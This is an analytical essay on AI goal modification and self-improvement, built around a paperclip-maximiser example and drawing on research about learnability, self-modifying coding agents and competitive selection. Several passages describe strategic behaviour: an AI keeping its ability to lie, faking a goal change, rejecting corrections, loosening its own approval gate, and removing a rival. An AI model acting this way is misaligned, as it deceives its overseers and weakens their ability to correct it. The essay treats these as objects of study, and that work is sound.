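Giving up the ability to lie can also leave an AI worse off. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one and raid the surrounding fields if unsure. Suppose the AI would lose 20 clips in a raid and 100 if the castle were destroyed. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores its claims and always raids, so the AI loses 20. If everyone knows that it cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence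 will reveal a weak one. It then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average, so it should keep its ability to lie even though others know about it.

Miller and colleagues also raise several difficulties for their own proposal. The AI would do better if it could persuade others that it had changed its goal without changing it, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. They may suspect a hidden program that will later restore the old goal, and the changed AI may have to spend resources searching itself for one. In repeated dealings, a good reputation might earn some of the same trust without a rewrite, though a reputation is worth less if an agent can publicly rewrite itself after breaking its word.

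Later changes pose the greatest danger to the original goal. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance, and both now value clips and tacks equally. They meet a powerful third AI that loves tacks, hates clips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, the extra tacks may more than make up for a universe without clips, so both agree. The former paperclip AI now wants to get rid of paperclips, even though it approved each change by the value function it had at the time.

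The AI could have protected itself by making its new value function reject any later change that was worse by the original one. But Miller and colleagues note that the AI's partners will trust it less if its earlier goals make its present goal easier to change. They also set aside which decision theory the AI would follow, although they expect it to matter in cases such as blackmail. If others could predict its decisions, an agent using functional decision theory might get many of the same benefits without changing its goal. Even an agent using causal decision theory could often use something like Schelling's bet, which gives the buyer a new reason to refuse a high price without changing his wish for the house.

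## Learning systems whose improvements damage later learning

When the paperclip AI gives up a material, it can list what it has lost. A modification might instead damage its ability to learn, which is harder to notice because the AI can keep performing well while conditions stay familiar. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when this happens. The paper's original title, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, refers to the fact that a change can improve an agent's performance while eroding the conditions it needs to learn reliably afterwards.

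### Hypotheses, capacity and generalisation

Suppose the factory AI has to predict from a wire's thickness whether the wire will snap when bent into a clip. A hypothesis is a rule that answers yes or no for every thickness, and the AI's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can represent. The AI learns by choosing the rule in its class that makes the fewest mistakes on records of past tests. The rule generalises if it does about as well on new wire as it did on the records.

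The capacity of a class measures how flexible its rules are. Wang, Dorchen and Jin mostly use VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "a wire thinner than k snaps" have a VC dimension of 1, because k can be chosen to give either answer for a single wire, but with two wires, no k makes the thicker one snap and the thinner one hold.

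Polynomials, the paper's example, allow more complicated rules. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so a rule that predicts snapping wherever the polynomial is positive can switch its answer up to d times as the wire gets thicker. The VC dimension of these rules is d + 1.

A class is learnable in the paper's sense if a fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in the class, whatever mixture of wire the supplier sends. The number may depend on how close and how confident the AI has to be. Unlimited capacity makes this impossible. Suppose wire comes in 2,000 equally common thicknesses and the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of snapping. After 1,000 examples, the AI has seen at most half of the thicknesses and has no information about the others. Averaged over all the patterns, it misjudges half of the unseen thicknesses, so its overall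 error rate is at least 25 per cent. With unlimited capacity, the same argument works for any number of examples, using twice as many thicknesses as examples.

### Edits that improve the score and spoil the learning

Suppose all wire below a certain thickness snaps and thicker wire holds, but the testing machine records the wrong result one time in ten. A threshold rule then matches about 90 per cent of the records. If the threshold is learned from enough records, the rule correctly predicts whether almost any new wire will snap.

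The AI now edits itself to use polynomials, and raises the degree whenever its rule fails to match a record. It soon matches every record, including the faulty ones. But each faulty record distorts its rule for wire of similar thickness, so it misjudges about one new wire in ten. More records don't help, because the share of faulty ones stays the same. The edits have raised the AI's score on its records from 90 to 100 per cent, but it can no longer learn the task.

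A longer list of plans is never worse for an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected value. These edits add rules and remove none, but they can still damage later learning because this AI picks the rule that best fits its records. An AI that allowed for faulty tests could keep the polynomials and still predict with a simple threshold.

Losing options can also prevent learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin show that threshold rules, which are easy to learn on an ordinary computer, become unlearnable on a machine whose memory has a fixed number of states. Suppose the factory AI moves its inspection program to a faster chip with only four memory states. The program can then arrive at only four different rules, however many examples it is given. If a new supplier's wire could have any of five thresholds, the old computer could have learned whichever was correct, but on the chip at least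 two of the five must lead to the same rule. For at least one of those two thresholds, that rule will misjudge some of the wire that falls between them.

If the chip can represent the threshold for today's wire, the AI detects only the higher speed. Like the steel rebuild, the new chip improves efficiency but removes options that matter only if the supply changes.

### Five parts that an agent can edit

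Wang, Dorchen and Jin divide a learning agent into five parts and study edits to one part at a time.

| Part | Example of an edit | Effect on later learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A new update rule or stopping point | Cannot make up for unlimited capacity |
| Representation | Polynomials of a higher degree | Can raise capacity directly |
| Architecture | More layers, or a separate planner and checker | Depends on which rules the new design can represent |
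| Substrate | A different processor or memory | None between general-purpose computers, but too little memory can prevent learning |
| Metacognition | A new rule for choosing and approving edits | Determines which other edits the agent makes |

The agent in their model makes an edit if it can prove that the edit will immediately increase its utility. This test is more short-sighted than Schmidhuber's, which also counts the improvements a machine might find by continuing to search.

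The central theorem concerns every rule that the agent could ever come to represent by making edits that pass its own test. Write G for this whole collection. The agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if some finite number K satisfies

VC(G) ≤ K

If the limit exists, a standard result gives a sufficient number of examples for a class of that capacity. Otherwise, the argument about unseen thicknesses applies.

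An earlier version of the paper set the limit on each hypothesis class separately, but that is not enough. Suppose the AI rewrites itself every night to contain only one rule, chosen to fit all the records so far. A class with one rule has a VC dimension of zero, so every version of the AI looks as simple as possible. But if the AI can reach a rule for every pattern of records, G has unlimited capacity, and the AI is memorising its records by rewriting itself.

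To prove that an agent crosses this boundary and destroys its own ability to learn, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that its utility includes a bonus for higher capacity, and that it can always find an edit that raises capacity without worsening its fit to the evidence. The theorem therefore does not show that self-improving agents in general will cross the boundary. Few designers would deliberately include such a bonus, but Wang, Dorchen and Jin add that an agent without one can still cross the boundary if nothing stops it from making edits that raise capacity, as the wire example illustrates.

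Crossing the boundary removes only a worst-case guarantee, and modern neural networks often generalise much better than such guarantees predict, as the paper acknowledges. The theorems also assume that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, but a factory may change its suppliers.

### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side of the boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose that it accept an edit only if the edit passes two tests:

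- **Validation:** on cases that the agent did not train on, the new version's error rate is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new hypothesis class lies within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number of training examples, m.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error rate and the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. If ε is two percentage points and τ is one, the new version's measured error must be at least five points lower than the old one's, for example 15 per cent instead of 20. The old version's true error is then at least 18 per cent and the new one's at most 17, so the edit lowers the true error by at least one point.

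The capacity limit keeps ε small. With n validation cases and an accepted failure probability of δ, ε is roughly proportional to

√((K(m) + log(1/δ)) / n)

An agent that uses more flexible rules therefore needs more validation cases to be equally sure of an improvement. The acceptance rule also limits how many times the agent can change. If its error starts at 20 per cent and no rule in the family does better than 5 per cent, it can accept at most 15 edits that each cut the error by one percentage point.

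The rule rejects a new version that is only three points better, because the measurement can't reliably detect so small a gain. It also confines the agent to the chosen family, even if the best rule lies outside it. Here an agent gives up options to keep learning reliably, so a designer who wanted to preserve learning would not try to keep as many options open as possible.

Neither gate sets a minimum capacity. An edit that deleted every rule except the one that best suits today's wire would pass the capacity gate, and it would pass the validation gate if that rule were accurate enough. The agent would then be unable to learn anything about tomorrow's wire.

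### Keeping an agent teachable

A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), adds such a minimum. It calls an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted edits, the agent can still take in new information from people, including corrections and changed goals. It proposes a "learnability floor", a rule that a system rejects any edit that would leave it too hard to correct. It also suggests reserving part of the system's capacity for later correction, so that the system can't use all its capacity to improve present performance.

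An agent could become unteachable while still passing ordinary tests. It might delete concepts that its present task doesn't require but that people would need to correct it. It might give corrections less and less weight when it updates itself, or adopt an approval rule that rejects any edit that would make it easier to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin compare this to "loss of plasticity", the tendency of neural networks to get worse at learning from new data after long training. Ordinary networks lose plasticity as a side effect of training, but a self-modifying agent might choose changes that cause that loss.

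Their experiment is small and uses artificial data. They trained two copies of the same classifier and stopped training one once the combined size of its updates reached a fixed limit. They then gave both the same limited correction and measured how much each improved on held-out cases.

| | Stopped at the limit | Trained beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Combined size of updates | 2.40 | 5.76 |
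| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy after correction | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Gain from correction | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

Further training left accuracy almost unchanged but nearly doubled the gap between test and training loss. The correction also helped about 12 per cent less. But the two gains from the correction differed by 0.0006, which is several times smaller than the variation the paper reports around each (0.0039 and 0.0033). The experimenters decided when training stopped, so neither classifier modified itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin present the study as an illustration, not as evidence about advanced systems.

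A maximiser with a fixed value function would act to preserve its goals, so it would not keep itself teachable in every respect. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest that agents may protect themselves against corrections that would lower their expected utility. The paperclip AI might therefore accept an edit that removed its ability to learn new goals but reject one that stopped it learning about new wire.

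The same incentive may lead an agent that can edit its own approval rule, or gate, to loosen it whenever it blocks a change that would benefit the agent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose keeping the rule outside the agent's control, for example in protected hardware or an external approval system. If the agent can edit the rule, another rule has to govern those edits, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

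### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have built agents that rewrite much of their own software, using tests instead of proofs to judge the changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with a program that gives the model its tools and organises its work. The agent can rewrite this program, but the language model stays the same.

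The system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The search program tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

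After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and ways to review their own work.

The archive makes it safer to accept a bad edit. It keeps agents with mediocre scores, and each still has some chance of becoming a parent. If a child is a dead end, the search can return to an earlier agent, much as the factory AI in an earlier example could reverse the steel rebuild. The full system did better than both a version that always built on the most recent agent and one in which the original agent made all the modifications. Step 4 prevents the most extreme kind of narrowing, since an agent that scored well but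 could no longer edit code would not enter the archive.

In these systems, the agents propose changes, but the outer search program selects which agents to keep and build on. Zhang and colleagues fixed that program in advance, and the agents cannot modify it. The experiments are therefore evidence about the effects of a selection rule, not about the agents' preferences.

### High scores and poor descendants

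Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself, because improving itself is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They compared the score that guided each search with the best score among an agent's descendants, for the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system called SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) and a new system of their own.

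An agent's own benchmark score guides both the Darwin machine and SICA. The correlation between that score and the best descendant's score ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 when agents with more test results were given more weight. Squaring these figures suggests that an agent's own score accounts for about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score. Some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some lower-scoring agents had descendants that progressed much further.

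Noise may explain part of the correlation's weakness, since the search tests many agents on only a few tasks. But high-scoring agents also tend to get more children, and so more chances of an outstanding one, which would inflate the correlation.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the test results of the whole clade:

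clade score = tests passed ÷ (tests passed + tests failed)

Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tests and its two children pass eight each. Agent B passes nine, but its children pass 13 and 14. Although A's own score is higher, at 60 per cent against 45, the search will usually build on B because its clade score is 36 out of 60 against A's 28. The search sometimes picks a lower-scoring clade, especially when few results are available and the score is uncertain.

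When testing the clade score, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the branch containing the agent's best descendant, so the score could not include the result it was supposed to predict. They then compared the three systems, starting each from the same agent and allowing 800 tests.

| | SICA | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench Verified | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
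| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Final score, SWE-bench Verified (start: 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |

The Huxley machine also used less processor time than the Darwin machine, 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench Verified and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. These gains are weaker evidence than the correlations. The SWE-bench comparison used 60 tasks, and the Huxley machine's lead was only two tasks. The Huxley machine also ran more work in parallel and stopped testing weak agents sooner, so the clade score doesn't account for all the time saved. If every agent is weighted equally, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.512, only slightly above SICA's 0.444.

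Coding agents that repeatedly edit themselves may also become too specialised in a benchmark. Wang, Dorchen and Jin warn that each edit can look justified by the visible tests while the range of programs the agent might become grows faster than the evidence can support. Results from the Huxley machine are some evidence against such overspecialisation. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the resulting agent scored 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the original agent. On both benchmarks, it solved about 15 per cent more tasks than the original.

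### Later versions

Several systems from 2026 change how the search creates or judges new agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin machine by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes and applies modifications. In the original, people wrote the mechanism that generates self-improvement instructions and designed it for coding benchmarks, which limits its use in other fields. An agent that can edit this procedure might accept a lower score now to become better at improving itself.

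*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents attempted the same task to find features that would be useful for a child agent to inherit. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two more successors. Group-Evolving Agents combine features from separate branches, so a useful feature can spread beyond the branch where it first appeared. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that provides an extra signal before the full test and evolves alongside the coding agent.

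The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a recent system that changes its own tools while running rather than relying on a long search through an archive.

### What a maximiser would have to know

A rule that looks only at present performance will accept an edit that raises today's score and prevents better edits later. Suppose the paperclip AI has ten days left and must choose between two programs. The fast one makes 120 clips a day but allows no further improvement. The flexible one makes 105 a day, and with probability q the AI will find an improvement to it that raises output to 150 from day three onwards. The expected totals are:

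- fast program: 1,200
- flexible program: 1,050 + 360q

A rule based on the present score chooses the fast program whatever q is. An ideal maximiser would also count the later improvement, so it would choose the flexible program if q were above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If q were lower, it would knowingly give up further improvement, like a Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher. With five days left, the flexible program would be better only if q exceeded 56 per cent, and with three days left it could never be better.

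Wang, Piękos and colleagues make a version of this objection precise. They define an agent's true clade value as the expected score of the best agent its line will eventually produce. They prove that a search with access to this value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget and that each modification uses one unit of it. The first assumption fails for the paperclip AI, because the clips it makes along the way also count.

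In practice, the maximiser has to estimate q. To do so, it needs to know what undiscovered improvements each program would still allow, how well its modified self would search for them, whether that self would accept them, and how much time it has left. If it badly underestimates q, it will choose the fast program while correctly maximising expected value by its own beliefs. Tětek and colleagues call this kind of error imperfect knowledge.

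The Huxley machine estimates an agent's potential from how its descendants perform. A new agent has none, so its clade score is at first just its own benchmark score, and the search can improve the estimate only by building and testing children. If they score poorly, the search can move to another branch. An AI about to change its only copy permanently has no descendants to learn from and no other branch to return to.

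Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It suits a system that has to learn during a single life. At intervals, the system checks whether its recent modifications have led to a higher long-term rate of reward and undoes those that have not. This corrects a poor forecast, but only if the modifications have left the system able to undo them.

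The paperclip AI could also experiment on copies of itself before choosing, which would help it for the same reason that news about the steel would. If it thinks q is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, and a trial would reveal which, the trial would raise its expected total from 1,230 clips to 1,287. The trial is therefore worth running if it uses resources worth fewer than 57 clips.

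## Competition with agents that accept every efficiency gain

An AI that tests a modification on copies of itself loses time that a less careful rival does not. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One makes paperclips, refuses every narrowing modification and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other makes staples, accepts every such modification and grows by 6 per cent. After t years, the paperclip AI's share of their combined resources is

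1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 1.06ᵗ)

| Years | Paperclip AI's size | Staple AI's size | Paperclip AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 132 | 339 | 28% |
| 200 | 17,000 | 115,000 | 13% |
| 500 | 39 billion | 4.5 trillion | 0.9% |

The paperclip AI never gets poorer, and its value function counts clips, so the staple AI's greater size doesn't directly matter to it. Relative size matters if both AIs need something in limited supply, or if the stronger AI can take from the weaker one, as in Gans's jungle economy. Shortages are hard to avoid, because anything that grows 39-billion-fold will run short of some resource.

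### Choosing when a rival can accept

Suppose a large tract of land will open in 100 years, and the two AIs will divide it in proportion to their size. Almost all the clips and staples they will ever make depend on this land. The only modification available raises an AI's growth from 5 to 6 per cent but makes it permanently dependent on steel. The steel has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the century. If it fails, any AI that accepted the modification shuts down for good.

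Without a rival, the paperclip AI would get all the land at either rate of growth. It would refuse, because the extra speed would gain it nothing and a steel failure could ruin it. With a rival, its expected share of the land is:

| | Staple AI refuses | Staple AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI refuses | 50% | 35% |
| Paperclip AI accepts | 65% | 45% |

If only the staple AI accepts, for example, the paperclip AI gets 28 per cent of the land when the steel lasts and all of it when the steel fails, an average of 35 per cent. The paperclip AI does better by accepting, whatever the staple AI does. Refusing would keep aluminium available but reduce the paperclip AI's share whenever the steel lasts, from 72 to 50 per cent if the staple AI refuses and from 50 to 28 per cent if the staple AI accepts.

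A rival's acceptance can weaken the case for accepting. If its rival refuses, the paperclip AI should accept when the steel has more than a 69 per cent chance of lasting. If its rival accepts, that chance must be above 82 per cent, because an AI that refuses alone inherits everything if the steel fails. When the chance is between 69 and 82 per cent, the AIs are playing Chicken, like the two lorries.

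At 90 per cent, both AIs accept and expect 45 per cent of the land each, although they would expect 50 per cent each if both refused. Both would therefore gain by agreeing to refuse. But either could raise its own share to 65 per cent by secretly breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to inspect or bind the other.

A lead would also help the paperclip AI. To have half the land after a century of slower growth, it would have to start 2.6 times as large as its rival. If the land opened after 500 years, it would have to start 114 times as large. Each doubling of its lead makes up for only about 73 years of slower growth, so a lead is most useful when the competition has a known end.

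The AI might instead try to stop its rival. If it could prevent the staple AI from accepting, it would accept the modification itself and expect 65 per cent of the land. If it could remove the staple AI, it would be alone again and would refuse the modification. It would sacrifice up to 55 per cent of the land to remove the staple AI, since it expects only 45 per cent otherwise.

### What an agent would choose and which agents remain

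Competition can also shift resources towards agents that accept efficiency gains, even if no agent changes its choice. Suppose 100 AIs start with equal resources, and 99 of them always refuse gains that narrow their options. If the refusers grow by 5 per cent a year and the one accepter by 6, the accepter has 54 per cent of all resources after 500 years and 99 per cent after 1,000. A prediction that nearly every AI would refuse could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how most resources end up being used.

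Selection can work against accepters too. Suppose the AIs grow independently, with no limit on resources, but the steel has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each century. After 100 years, an accepter's expected size is 0.9 × 339, or about 305, compared with 132 for a refuser. The ratio of their expected sizes grows every century, so an AI that reinvests everything and counts only the clips it makes at the end should accept. But the accepter has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 4 per cent chance of surviving 3,000. After 3,000 years, the only survivors would probably be refusers, even though accepting had the higher expected value throughout.

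### The case that competition selects for intelligence

Some writers expect competition to eliminate the paperclip AI's goal as well as its caution. They are responding to the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines this as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that creating such an agent is no harder than pursuing its goal. For example, if aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of them.

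*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce one. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that agents do better in complex environments if their goals lead directly to greater intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world. On this view, the drives that Omohundro described as useful for almost any purpose eventually become the agent's final goal.

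The essay counts preserving options as an advantage, so it does not predict success for an agent that accepts every narrowing modification. Such an agent might be fast in familiar conditions but fail when they changed. In the essay's account, the winning agent would accept modifications that increased its general ability to act.

A related argument is about power instead of intelligence. An agent has limited foresight and resources, so using them for other purposes leaves less for gaining power. Agents that seek only power should therefore gradually displace the rest. The same thing might happen inside a single large agent if the parts best at gaining influence came to direct the whole.

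### The running cost of a goal

According to the selection essay, an AI has to work to keep valuing paperclips. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to translate "paperclip", a human idea about bent wire, into the new terms. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against competitors that don't have this burden. The author calls the burden an "alignment tax" and thinks it could be decisive in a ruthless competition.

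The essay does not estimate the tax, and the outcome depends on how the tax changes as the agent grows. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and can each earn 6 per cent a year on whatever they invest, but one must use 1 per cent of each year's earnings to maintain its goal. That AI grows by 5.94 per cent a year, so its share of their combined resources falls to 36 per cent after 1,000 years and to less than 1 per cent after 10,000.

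If the burden is instead a fixed amount, the AI loses almost nothing. Suppose both AIs start with 1,000 units of resources and one uses a single unit each year to maintain its goal. Its share of their combined resources never falls below 49.5 per cent, because one unit soon becomes trivial compared with its total. Storing a definition of "paperclip" seems to take a fixed amount of resources, but checking that every new factory and successor still follows the definition seems more likely to take an amount that grows with the agent.

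### Objections to the selection argument

A paperclip AI can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds, roughly, that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy their competitors' strategies. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser could compete in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally built.

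Copying a growth strategy requires patience. Suppose an AI can turn the metal for one clip this year into the metal for 1.06 clips next year. It will keep reinvesting if it values a clip made next year at more than about 94 per cent of a clip made this year. Until it starts making clips, it behaves just like an agent that wants only to grow. A less patient AI would make clips sooner and fall behind, even if it was equally intelligent.

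The selection essay accepts that an AI can gather resources and do science as a means to something else, but argues that the AI's motives must also survive reflection and new discoveries. It calls the idea of an AI clever enough to take over the world that never notices its goal was an accident of training contradictory. But an AI that maximises paperclips could notice this and still keep its goal, because it would judge any change of goal by the number of paperclips that would result. Similarly, many people know that evolution gave them their attachment to their children, and they stay attached. The selection argument therefore needs to show that agents which keep such goals lose resources or get replaced.

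A dominant agent might escape competitive pressure by defeating every rival before its goal puts it at a disadvantage. The essay's author regards this as the strongest objection to his view. He replies that an agent with no rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. This shows that the agent would have to stay intelligent, but it could do so for the sake of paperclips unless some of its parts or descendants acquired other goals and began to compete with it.

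The agent might prevent that with checks and backups. Suppose each new successor has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring the wrong goal, and an inspection misses one faulty successor in 1,000. After 10,000 successors, the chance that at least one with the wrong goal has passed inspection is about 10 per cent. A second, independent inspection of equal reliability reduces this to about 0.01 per cent. A goal could therefore last a very long time if the inspections fail independently and the agent can restore an earlier version of itself. Both conditions are hard to meet, because inspectors with a common design may miss the same faults and a corrupted successor would try to block the restoration.

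The environment may also favour agents that are not very intelligent. A commenter on the selection essay pointed to ants, which thrive because they are well adapted to particular surroundings. Small artificial agents could copy themselves very easily and take useful mechanisms from competitors far more reliably than animals can, so huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

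Thinking uses energy, so competition should eliminate any intelligence that does not help an agent obtain at least as much energy as it uses. How much intelligence remains depends on the problems agents face. When a questioner suggested that highly competitive agents might need little intelligence, Carlsmith answered that they would probably need intelligence to fight other agents and solve new problems. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

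The selection essay lists results that would count against its argument. One is that agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Another is that increasingly capable models keep their original training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. The essay reports no experiment on either.

### How slower-growing values could keep their share

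Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition that need different remedies. In negative-sum competition, every competitor ends up worse off than under some available alternative, as the two AIs do when both accept the steel modification. They all have a reason to coordinate, and he is optimistic that better technology will often make their commitments credible enough for them to do so.

Coordination may fail if one side has no wish to avoid the waste. Carlsmith's main example is agents with "locust-like" values, who care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Locusts that reach a new galaxy might burn most of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip AI would not do this, because it wants to make the galaxy into clips. It could agree with the utilitarian that neither would burn galaxies, but it has no similar deal to offer locusts, because burning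 galaxies is their aim.

Other values can bring smaller handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies freely, and an agent that protects fragile humans has something for its enemies to attack. An agent that does not care what its descendants value saves the resources others use to keep their goals from drifting. This resembles the tax in the selection essay, but Carlsmith does not claim that it will decide the outcome.

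Slower-growing values could keep their share if defence is much easier than attack. Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs have claimed every available resource after 100 years and neither can take anything from the other. The paperclip AI then keeps its 28 per cent permanently, however fast its rival could have grown. If attack is easier, the paperclip AI may have to put more and more of its resources into weapons, and locusts would have no interest in limiting the arms race.

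Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure that space warfare favours defenders. One commenter on the talk put the probability that it does at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter added that even a weak agent might destroy everything if physics allows a catastrophe such as vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a different state, and that a race to launch space probes could favour agents that do not stop to reflect.

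It is also possible that no fast-growing rival with the relevant values will emerge. Carlsmith admits that locusts are a somewhat contrived example, since he chose them from all possible value systems for being hard to beat. However, he also describes a gradual pressure in their direction, as agents that begin to value growth for its own sake gain a small advantage over those that do not.

If such rivals are likely, the remaining protection is to restrict competition, for instance by banning the creation of locust-like agents or limiting expansion, reproduction and military power. In the two-AI example, a 5 per cent cap on growth would hold the paperclip AI's share at its level when the cap began. A cap imposed after 100 years would preserve a 28 per cent share, and one imposed after 500 years would preserve less than 1 per cent.

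Carlsmith finds such control frightening and compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Restrictions might produce tyranny or stagnation. They might also fail, because their enforcers would need great foresight and would face conflict and drifting values within their own system. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like values.

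A questioner suggested that a civilisation that had limited its growth might later meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the limited civilisation would lose to fully grown power-maximisers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. He guessed that no such meeting will happen, because life may be so rare that no aliens are within reach.
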